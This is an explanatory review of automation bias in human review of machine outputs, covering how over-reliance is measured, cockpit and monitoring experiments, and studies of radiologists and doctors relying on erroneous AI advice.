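# Automation bias and human review in licensing, examinations and other high-stakes assessment

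## What is automation bias, and how is it measured?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking other available information. Suppose an examiner must decide whether a learner has passed a driving test. Before she has watched the video of the drive or looked at her own notes, a screen shows her a fail that software computed from the car's sensor data, for braking too late at a junction. She confirms the fail without checking either. If the video would have shown that the learner braked in time, she has made the mistake typical of automation bias, because she treated the software's result as a reason not to check evidence that was easily available.

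The term comes from research on aircraft cockpits, and researchers now apply it wherever a person reviews a machine's output, from X-rays to essay marks. This arrangement is usually called a human in the loop, meaning that a person must confirm, or can change, the machine's output before it takes effect. An override is a human decision that replaces the machine's result with a different one. The case for employing a reviewer is that she will override the wrong results and keep the right ones. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) write in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people should follow a recommendation if and only if it is correct, and that people in experiments often fail to do this.

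They make two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong recommendation, as the examiner did. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not report it. For example, if the sensors cannot register whether the learner looked over his shoulder before pulling out, the list of faults on the screen is empty, and an examiner who works from the list misses a fault that the video plainly shows. Such errors often stem from complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. An examiner who watches only one video in fifty may therefore be behaving sensibly if the software is wrong once in ten thousand drives.

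Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which a person rejects a machine's advice that is better than their own judgement. If a driving examiner rejects sensor readings because she trusts her own impression of the drive, but she is wrong more often than the sensors are, she makes the results worse.

Much of the difficulty in measuring automation bias is that an error can be seen afterwards, at least in principle, but the habit that produced it usually can't. A commission error does not prove automation bias, because the examiner may have watched the whole video and misjudged it, as she would have done without the software. Similarly, rejecting a correct result does not prove aversion.

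In licensing and examinations, the decision usually comes from comparing a candidate's score with a cut score, the score at which a candidate passes. A false pass means passing a candidate who lacks the required competence, and a false fail means failing one who has it. A machine scoring error changes the decision only if it moves the score across the cut. If the cut is 60 and the software gives 57 to an essay that deserves 61, the four-mark error fails a candidate who should pass, while the same error at 85 doesn't change the result. A commission error can produce a false pass or a false fail. Omission errors tend to help the candidate, because what goes unreported is normally a fault or a sign of cheating.

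### Where the person stands

In the driving test above, the examiner looks at the screen before she looks at the drive. This is one of five points in the process where an examining body can put her, and the choice affects which errors she can make and which errors anyone can detect later.

A driving examiner can watch the drive and record a pass or a fail before she sees the machine's result, and then revise her decision if she chooses. This requires a full human assessment of every candidate, but it leaves a record of her unaided judgment.

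Examiners work faster when they see the machine's result first, because a glance at the video will often seem enough. This order is also closer to ordinary practice, as Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions include no independent human judgement before the software is used. The file then contains only the machine's result and the final decision, not what the examiner would have decided alone.

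In parallel marking, an examiner marks a script without seeing the mark the software gave it. A rule settles any difference, for instance by averaging the two marks or sending the script to another examiner. The first examiner therefore cannot follow the software's recommendation, but a second examiner who settles the difference can if he knows which mark came from the software.

Some bodies have people review only flagged cases. Cheating-detection software, for example, often scans every candidate's recording and picks out a few for a person to look at. Reviewers can still make commission errors on those recordings. Any cheating the software misses becomes an omission error, because nobody looks at the unflagged recordings.

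Finally, she can hear appeals after the machine has decided. By then the result has taken effect, so strictly speaking there is no human in the loop, and she sees a case only when a candidate complains. Candidates rarely appeal against a pass they did not deserve, so appeals can provide some evidence about false fails but almost none about false passes.

### What researchers count

The easiest measure to obtain is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the machine's result. For pass/fail decisions, the override rate is the remaining share. Any licensing body that logs both the machine's results and the final decisions can calculate these rates, which is probably why people so often cite them as evidence that review is working.

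When an examiner and a machine both fail a learner, the examiner may have followed the machine or reached the same view herself, so agreement alone does not show reliance. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore insist on a design in which people answer, receive the advice, and then answer again. Researchers can then measure switching, which is how often people abandon their first answer for the machine's.

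Whether switching is good or bad depends on how accurate the software is. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 94 student and qualified radiographers to look for abnormalities on X-rays of the arm and hand, showed them the software's output, and asked whether they wanted to change their minds. The software was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Frequent switching would be alarming with software that inaccurate, but welcome with software that was right 99% of the time.

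So the count has to take account of who was right. In a pass/fail task the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. In four of them the advice merely confirms the first answer, and Schemmer and colleagues set those aside. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the four that remain:

- The person starts out right, the advice is wrong, and she keeps her answer (correct self-reliance).
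- She starts out right, the advice is wrong, and she gives way (over-reliance).
- She starts out wrong, the advice is right, and she adopts it (correct AI reliance).
- She starts out wrong, the advice is right, and she keeps her answer anyway (incorrect self-reliance).

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two ratios that summarise these outcomes. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which people kept their answer. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which people switched to the advice.

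The measured rate of over-reliance changes a great deal if it leaves out cases in which the machine only confirmed the examiner's own error. Suppose the machine wrongly fails 100 learners. The examiner had already decided to fail 40 of them and keeps to that decision. She had decided to pass the other 60, but changes 18 of those to fails. Counting every wrong result she endorsed gives a rate of 58%, while counting only the correct decisions she gave up gives 18 out of 60, or 30%. A licensing authority can use the first figure to see how many wrong fails survive review, and a researcher can use the second to see how often the machine's result led her to abandon a correct decision.

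Researchers have not settled on one way to measure over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. About ten compared participants' final decisions with the advice, about ten counted only cases where participants initially disagreed with it, and two used another scheme. Rates of "over-reliance" from different experiments may therefore not be comparable. In most of the 22, participants also rated their trust in the system or how confident they felt. Raees and Papangelis conclude that such ratings, which measure attitudes rather than behaviour, do not necessarily show whether people relied on the right advice.

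An experiment with military cadets shows how much the measured rate of automation bias depends on which trials are counted. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who had done the same task in an earlier survey. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw a recommendation from an algorithm or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could keep or change their answer. In the easier rounds with an algorithm as adviser, the public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. For the wrong-advice trials alone,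 Kahn and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate rates of 18.2% and 8.3%, roughly twice as high.

Kahn and colleagues also report that participants rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials in both groups, and conclude that people discount good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. That rejection rate looks doubtful. They say they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 people with five easy rounds each, and an algorithm as adviser in about 45% of rounds, make roughly 1,580 trials, and the tally for the public contains 1,592. The count therefore seems to include nearly every easy trial with algorithmic advice, even those in which the participant was right from the start and had no reason to switch. If so, many of the reported rejections are cases where the participant agreed with the advice. Kahn and colleagues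 acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer. They also acknowledge that the design cannot detect omission errors, because participants who received no recommendation got no second chance to answer.

Schoeffer and colleagues object more generally that people asked for a first answer may anchor on it and become harder to sway than they would be in ordinary work. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for a first answer, and 20 recruited novices rather than people who knew the task or the system. An examiner who sees "fail" on her screen before making her own judgment may well accept wrong results more often than participants did in those experiments.

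Where the answer is a mark on a scale, researchers use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift their answer toward the advice. The calculation divides the distance the person moved by the distance between her first answer and the advice:

weight of advice = |final − initial| / |advice − initial|

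Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first judgement towards the advice they receive. An examiner who first gives an essay 50, sees a machine mark of 60 and settles on 54 has a weight of advice of 0.4. A weight of 0 means she kept her first mark, and 1 means she adopted the machine's. The measure is undefined when the two marks are equal, and it doesn't assess the quality of the advice. It also fits poorly with a cut score, because a small difference in weight can change the result. If the cut is 55, this candidate fails at a weight of 0.4 and passes at 0.5.

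### Two reviewers with the same agreement rate

An examining body needs two separate acceptance rates, one for right results and one for wrong ones, because an overall rate can hide how reviewers respond to errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall share of appropriate responses by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance. The explanations therefore produced no measurable improvement in overriding wrong advice, which is the purpose of human review.

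The two rates combine into a simple identity for a pass/fail decision. Let m be the machine's accuracy, a the rate at which the reviewer accepts right advice, and r the rate at which she rejects wrong advice. Then

final accuracy = m·a + (1 − m)·r

The first term is the right results she leaves alone, and the second is the wrong results she reverses. Schoeffer and colleagues write the same sum as correct adherence plus correct overriding, each as a share of all decisions. The formula works because the decision has only two options, so rejecting a wrong "fail" always produces the right answer. It would not hold for marks out of 100, since an examiner can reject a wrong 57 and replace it with a 70 that is also wrong.

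The agreement rate combines the same quantities differently. It is m·a + (1 − m)·(1 − r), so every wrong result that the reviewer waves through raises it. Now take software that is right 90% of the time and two reviewers. Reviewer A accepts 98% of right results and rejects 30% of wrong ones. Reviewer B accepts 95% of right results and rejects 3% of wrong ones. For every 1,000 candidates:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
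|---|---|---|
| Right results accepted | 882 | 855 |
| Right results overridden | 18 | 45 |
| Wrong results accepted | 70 | 97 |
| Wrong results overridden | 30 | 3 |
| Agreement with the machine | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Final accuracy | 91.2% | 85.8% |

Reviewers A and B each override 48 of the software's results in 1,000, so their agreement rates are the same. Reviewer A corrects 30 mistakes and introduces 18, which raises accuracy from the software's 90% to 91.2%. Reviewer B corrects 3 and introduces 45, which lowers accuracy to 85.8%, so the licensing body would make fewer mistakes by using the software without B.

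These two cases are not unusual. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) calculates the highest and lowest final accuracy possible when an AI is right 66.7% of the time and a person follows 66.7% of its recommendations. Final accuracy is 100% if the person overrides only wrong recommendations, and 33.3% if they override only right ones. High agreement narrows this range but still leaves accuracy uncertain. For the software in the table, an agreement rate of 95.2% is compatible with any accuracy from 85.2% to 94.8%.

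Final accuracy is a better measure, but it can also mislead. Schoeffer and colleagues observe that a new interface or training course may raise accuracy only because people accept more of the machine's recommendations. With a machine as accurate as the one in the table, Reviewer B's accuracy would rise by several points if she accepted every recommendation without reading the files. Accuracy also treats false passes and false fails as equally bad, which few licensing authorities would accept. If all 30 of Reviewer A's corrections were for candidates the machine had wrongly failed, her review would do nothing to keep incompetent candidates off the road. The remedy is to calculate a and r separately for machine passes and machine fails.

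*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a more demanding standard. It compares a person's results with the best possible results from combining the information in their own prediction and the machine's. By that standard, even Reviewer A, who beats the software by 1.2 points, might be failing to use most of what she knows. The calculation requires her prediction from before she sees the advice, which the file won't contain if she is shown the machine's result first.

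An agreement or override rate alone is therefore not enough to tell whether review works. If an authority reports that its examiners uphold 95% of machine results, it could be employing A or B. To find out, someone has to establish the right answers for a sample of cases independently of the machine and the reviewer. Rainey and colleagues did this by taking the consensus of three to five existing radiological reports on each examination. The sample also has to be large, because r depends only on the cases that the machine got wrong. An audit of 200 decisions by software that is right 90% of the time will contain about 20 wrong results. If the reviewer caught six of them, the estimate of r is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. With software that is right 99% of the time, the same audit would contain about two wrong results, far too few to estimate r.

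## What did experiments with pilots and system monitors find?

The worry that people supervise machines poorly predates the experiments that tested it. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can increase the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, and also has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

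Taking over is hard for someone who no longer does the work. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while novices make it swing around the target. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may perform like a novice. He will also have to step in when the process is behaving abnormally and requires more skill than usual, and he won't have a clear picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before taking control to get a feel for the process, but there is no time for this in an emergency. She concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

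Watching is no easier, in her account. She cites laboratory research on vigilance showing that even highly motivated people cannot usefully watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no obvious basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to reject.

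Bainbridge reports no experiment of her own, and her claim about fading skill is difficult to test in a laboratory. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 young adults do simulated flight tasks by hand for ten minutes, then with one task automated for ten minutes, then by hand again. They found no significant loss when participants returned to manual control, but ten minutes is far too short for the kind of decay Bainbridge had in mind. Her claim about watching was easier to test.

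### Missing what the machine misses

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran the best-known test, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Across two experiments, 40 people worked at a desktop flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the aircraft's systems. The 1992 report details what appears to be the first experiment, with 24 adults aged 19 to 43.

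The software monitored four gauges. When a gauge's reading drifted from normal, the software normally lit a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the software failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the fault and press a key. A fault that the participant missed was therefore an omission error. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. In one group, the software's reliability stayed constant. It corrected 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) for half the participants and 9 (56.25%) for the other half. In the second group, its reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes.

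After the fourth block, people with changeable software were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while detection in the constant group stayed low. The experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, and the constant group improved but did not catch up.

Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the 87.5% and 56.25% subgroups, and concluded that consistency had made people complacent whatever the level of reliability. The evidence that the level made no difference is weak, because with 24 participants in all, each subgroup presumably had about six people, too few to rule out a sizeable difference. It would also be odd if software that missed seven faults every ten minutes made people as complacent as software that missed two.

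When monitoring was the only task, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. So participants could see the faults, but missed them when they had other work to do. This only partly qualifies Bainbridge's pessimism about monitoring, because even with the better software in the 1992 report, a person had about one fault to catch every five minutes, while an operator in a real plant may wait months for one.

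### Following what the machine recommends

The gauge-watching software never gave a wrong instruction, so it could not cause commission errors. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without a computer that also recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

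Eighty undergraduates, taking part for course credit, each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and had to press the right button whenever they passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters told the students that the aid was fallible and that the map and gauges were always right.

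Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. (Skitka's discussion section gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but her average implies 59%.) The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, or 65%. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

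In their abstract, Skitka and colleagues say that people without the aid outperformed people with it. Over all 100 events the NASA report has the opposite result, and splitting the average number of correct responses shows why:

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 12 on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

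Students who used the aid gained about 11 correct responses and lost about six. The unaided students had a near-perfect score on the 12 events partly because of how the events were scored. On six of them, these students had no wrong instruction to follow, and on the other six, any button press counted as noticing the event.

The experimenters set the aid to fail on 12 of every 100 events. If students had behaved the same way at other failure rates, the aid would have stopped helping once it failed on about one event in five, and a higher rate could have made it harmful.

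The students supervising the aid added almost nothing to its accuracy. In the earlier formula for final accuracy, m was 0.88, a was 0.94 and r was 0.47. The students corrected about 5.6 of the aid's 12 failures but got about five of its 88 successes wrong, so their score was within a point of what they would have scored by following it every time.

On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability, so overrating it does not explain why they relied on it. They guessed that it was right about 81% of the time when it announced events and 82% when it gave instructions, but the true figure was 94% for both. Students who gave higher estimates of how often its instructions were wrong made fewer errors of both kinds. Skitka describes this correlation in reverse, as if those who thought the aid most reliable had made the fewest errors, but the measure in her table is the estimated share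 of failures.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested professional pilots in a simulator because students in a simulated flying task might be careless in ways that professionals are not. The pilots were used to "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials, and the scenarios gave them opportunities to make omission and commission errors. In one scenario, the automated display warned of an engine fire that did not exist. Pilots shut the engine down although the other indicators showed no sign of a fire.

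Mosier and colleagues report that pilots, when later describing how they had made their decisions, were likely to "remember" expected cues that had never been present. A pilot who recalls a second indication of fire may sincerely believe that she checked, so her account cannot show whether she misread the instruments or never looked at them. Asking reviewers afterwards whether they examined the evidence is therefore a poor way to find out.

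Professional experience did not remove the problem. The same researchers then studied accountability, training and a second crew member as possible remedies.

### Complacency and automation bias as one problem of attention

For years, researchers studied complacency and automation bias separately. In complacency experiments people supervised an automatic process, while in automation bias experiments they used a decision aid. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed both lines of research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and argued that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of how people allocate attention.

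Their account is roughly that a person with several jobs gives most attention to those she must do by hand. She has little reason to look at the automated job while it seems to be going well, and because most lapses have no visible consequence, nothing corrects the habit. It leads to omission errors, and also to commission errors, because she acts on a wrong recommendation without taking in the evidence against it. She may even look at the instrument that contradicts the recommendation and fail to register what it shows. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems among experts as well as novices.

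The 1993 result fits this account well, because poor detection disappeared when people had nothing else to do. The student experiment fits less well. If the aid had let students shift their attention from the gauges to the joystick, their steering should have improved, but it did not. They also reported as much effort as students without the aid. Perhaps they paid less attention to the gauges without using that attention for anything helpful.

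Skitka distinguishes two possible reasons for commission errors. Some people may never look for other evidence, while others may see it but give the computer more weight. The record of button presses would be the same in either case.

### When is rare checking reasonable?

Moray and Inagaki objected to the word "complacency". In a passage that the aviation-safety firm Aerossurance quotes in *Complacency*, they write that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals. They argue that an operator with several things to watch cannot watch them all continuously. The best rate for checking each one depends on how often it goes wrong, how serious a missed failure would be and what the operator neglects while checking it. If a system rarely fails, that rate can be low. An operator who checks at the best rate will still miss some failures, so a missed failure does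 not by itself prove that the operator checked too rarely.

In the gauge-watching task, a fault stayed visible for ten seconds. A participant who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds would catch about a third of the faults that the software missed. To be sure of catching all of them, she would have to look every ten seconds, or 60 times in each ten-minute block, and with the better software she would find two faults in that time.

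How often participants should have checked the automation depends on the value of good steering, which the experimenters did not specify. In training, they asked participants to give the three tasks equal attention. Before the experiment proper, they told participants to focus on steering and fuel because the monitoring would be automated, but also to supervise the automation. These instructions do not establish a best rate of checking, so it is hard to say that anyone checked too little.

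*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to supply the missing standard by assigning costs to different ways of dividing attention in a simulated flight. In that model, the best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was. Applied to data from earlier experiments, the model indicated that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. But their monitoring became more efficient with time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

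Moray and Inagaki's objection does not refute the 1992 and 1993 findings, though. The constant and variable groups had the same instructions and faced the same average number of faults that the automation missed. If the constant group had looked away for good reason, they should have steered or managed fuel better than the variable group. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference on either task. The variable group seems to have caught more faults without doing worse on the other tasks, which suggests that the constant group could have done so too. With so few participants, however, a modest difference in steering or fuel management could have gone undetected.

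To tell complacency from sensible checking, a study has to record the checking itself, for example with an eye tracker or by hiding each instrument until the participant asks to see it. It also has to establish the best rate of checking, which means setting the failure rate, how long a failure stays visible, and the penalties for missing a failure and for looking away from other tasks. Participants must know these quantities or have a fair chance to learn them. Complacency is then how far their checking falls below the best rate.

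### How far the results reach

All of these experiments used simulators, where a mistake could not kill anyone, and the student and monitoring studies had between 24 and 80 participants. The software also failed far more often than would be acceptable in an aircraft. It isn't clear which way this biases the results, because rarer failures give people less reason to check but also fewer chances to make a mistake. Parasuraman and colleagues expected complacency to remain a danger with automation that was at least 99% reliable, but the best software they tested caught 87.5% of faults. The students with the aid also had a second source of evidence that was easy to consult and never wrong, which reviewers seldom have. Ignoring that source was plainly a mistake, but it may not be a mistake for a reviewer to ignore a blurred video or a colleague's hurried notes.

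Some recent work on these questions is conceptual. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply Bainbridge's argument to her own discipline in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, and ask whether its usual remedies of training, procedures, design and automation can also make problems worse. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) examine automation bias philosophically in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, in terms of deference, autonomy and moral agency.

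Newer experiments can give much lower error rates. The West Point cadets in Kahn and colleagues' experiment switched to wrong advice far less often than Skitka's students followed wrong instructions. But the cadets had already committed to an answer and had nothing else to do, while the students had not yet formed a view when the instruction appeared and were steering with one hand.

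## What have studies of doctors using AI found?

Medical researchers can test doctors at their everyday work, often on cases where a biopsy or later follow-up has confirmed the right answer. Mammography has the longest record. From around 2000, many hospitals used computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to look at again.

*Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) used a set of mammograms with unusually many cancers that the software had failed to mark. British film readers who saw the software's output recognised fewer of those cancers than a second group who read the same films without it. The additional misses were omission errors, and the readers seem to have treated an unmarked film as some evidence of a healthy breast.

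An aid can do this kind of harm and still look helpful on average. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed an experiment in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without the software. For the 44 readers who were worse at telling cancers from healthy breasts, the software raised detection of 45 fairly easy cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six best readers, it lowered detection of the 15 hardest cancers by 14.5 points. That is about 32 extra detections among the 44 and 13 lost among the six, so an average over all readers would hide the loss. The size of the loss is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 3.4 to 25.7 points), because six readers are very few and the analysis set the dividing lines between readers and between cancers after the results were in.

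In *Automation Bias* (2012), Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 studies, most of them medical. They pooled the few with comparable figures and estimated that wrong advice from a decision aid raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with having no aid. In a 2026 study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Pesapane and colleagues argue that computer-aided detection has a disappointing record partly because radiologists relied on its marks, and not only because of the software, which usually gets the blame.

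### Wrong suggestions and clinical experience

The most widely quoted figures on automation bias in medicine come from Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast-imaging findings, which helps doctors decide what to do next. A purported AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. It was wrong for 12 of the next 40.

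| Experience | Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. The very experienced radiologists had more than 15 years of practice on average, and Dratsch said in the release that he was surprised they were affected at all.

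The table shows that inexperienced radiologists were 79.7% accurate when the suggestions were correct and about 20% accurate when they were wrong. It doesn't show how much the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy, because nobody in the experiment read mammograms without suggestions. If these radiologists would have scored 60% unaided, then correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. Some of the gap could also reflect harder cases, because each radiologist's two percentages come from different mammograms. The radiologists made errors on 80.2% of the mammograms with wrong suggestions, but they may have followed those suggestions less often than that, because BI-RADS has several categories and a radiologist can reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong category.

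There are further reasons not to treat these figures as a rate for hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated, that its error rate far exceeded that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for any patient. Of these differences, the error rate matters most for estimating harm. If a system is wrong in 30% of cases and radiologists let 80% of its errors through, 24 of every 100 patients get a wrong result that a human has endorsed. If it is wrong in 2% of cases and radiologists let the same share through, fewer than two in 100 do.

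The share of wrong suggestions that radiologists let through would probably change too, though it is hard to say in which direction. Radiologists who rarely meet an error have less reason to check. But a radiologist who has just seen ten correct suggestions in a row on an unfamiliar system, with nothing at stake, may be less careful than she would be with a patient waiting. Real software's mistakes may also be harder or easier to spot than the ones an experimenter inserts. Dratsch and colleagues did establish that radiologists at every level are susceptible to wrong suggestions.

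Experience did help in their study. The inexperienced group was the most likely to follow suggestions that exaggerated a finding, with a mean bias score of 4.0, against 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar pattern for brain scans. Nine readers looked at 20 scans with and without AI annotations, some of which marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the false marks, but only 7 with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Each group presumably had three readers with ten scans each, so one expert who was unusually resistant to the AI's suggestions could account for much of the difference.

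These results seem to contradict Povyakalo and colleagues, who found that the best readers' performance suffered most. The results may differ because the errors were of different types. An expert can look at a harmless blood vessel that the software has marked and see that the mark is wrong. But if the software fails to mark a subtle cancer, there is no mark to check, and the expert's performance suffers more because she might have found the cancer unaided. Experience would then protect against commission errors much better than against omission errors. The evidence for this is thin, but a newer study of breast screening fits it.

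### When the software reports nothing

In that study, by Taib and colleagues, ten breast-screening readers from the British National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while the researchers tracked their eye movements. On cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it, as Sánchez reports. Taib and colleagues could measure this fall because, unlike Dratsch and colleagues, they compared readings of the same cases with and without AI.

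Skitka's record of button presses could not show whether people fail to look at the other evidence or look at it but give the machine more weight. The eye tracking helps answer this. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers fixed their gaze less often and for less time on the missed cancers, so at least part of the loss came with less searching. False alarms did little damage. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that readers maintained good specificity, meaning they still correctly cleared most healthy women, even though they also spent less time looking.

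The study had only ten readers, and the researchers deliberately filled the test set with AI errors. But Alberdi and colleagues had found the same thing with much older software. This is a problem for any system in which people mainly check alarms, because a missed case, unlike a false alarm, doesn't prompt anyone to look.

### Doctors and language models

A radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at the marked spot, but checking a written diagnosis takes much longer because the doctor has to redo most of the reasoning. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested what happens when an AI's written diagnosis is wrong. Their protocol is *Trust or Verify?* (2025), and the results are in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

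Researchers recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. Using the recommendations was optional, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group did.

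Doctors who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If this difference is an average across all six patients, and the flawed advice lowered scores only for the three patients whose advice contained errors, scores for those three were about 28 points lower. The flawed advice also reduced the accuracy of the doctors' first-choice diagnoses from 90.5% to 76.1%.

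The trial is good evidence that a 20-hour course does not eliminate automation bias in doctors. The course may still have helped, but every participant had taken it, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether doctors did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none.

Other experiments did include that comparison. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy well below the unaided level. The paper also says that correct advice raised the probability of a right decision tenfold. That must refer to the odds, since a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice impaired doctors' accuracy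 about equally whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a human expert. So some of what researchers call automation bias may be how doctors respond to any advice when they are unsure.

A doctor may change her answer without deferring to the AI. Rainey and colleagues found that their error-prone software improved radiographers' accuracy except in two cases. It did not help when it was wrong, and it did not help students when the X-ray showed an abnormality. The second exception is worrying because the task is to find abnormalities. The software had performed well in laboratory tests but poorly on images from a real hospital. Participants' trust in it fell during the study, although each saw only three examinations.

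*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists to explain the changes they made after seeing AI output. When they changed the category, their reasons were split fairly evenly between the AI pointing out a finding they had overlooked and trusting the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their stated confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. These are the trainees' own accounts of their reasoning, and we should be cautious about them, given the pilots who "remembered" a fire that had left no trace on their instruments.

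### Giving good advice too little weight

Doctors can also rely too little on AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) asked professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays, and varied whether they saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but the predictions did not on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

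Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with those of an ideal reasoner who combined the same information correctly. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same image. A misleading image may well lead both the software and the radiologist to the wrong answer, so their agreement should add less confidence than agreement between two separate sources. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless someone can correct these mistakes, a case should usually go to either the AI or a radiologist alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

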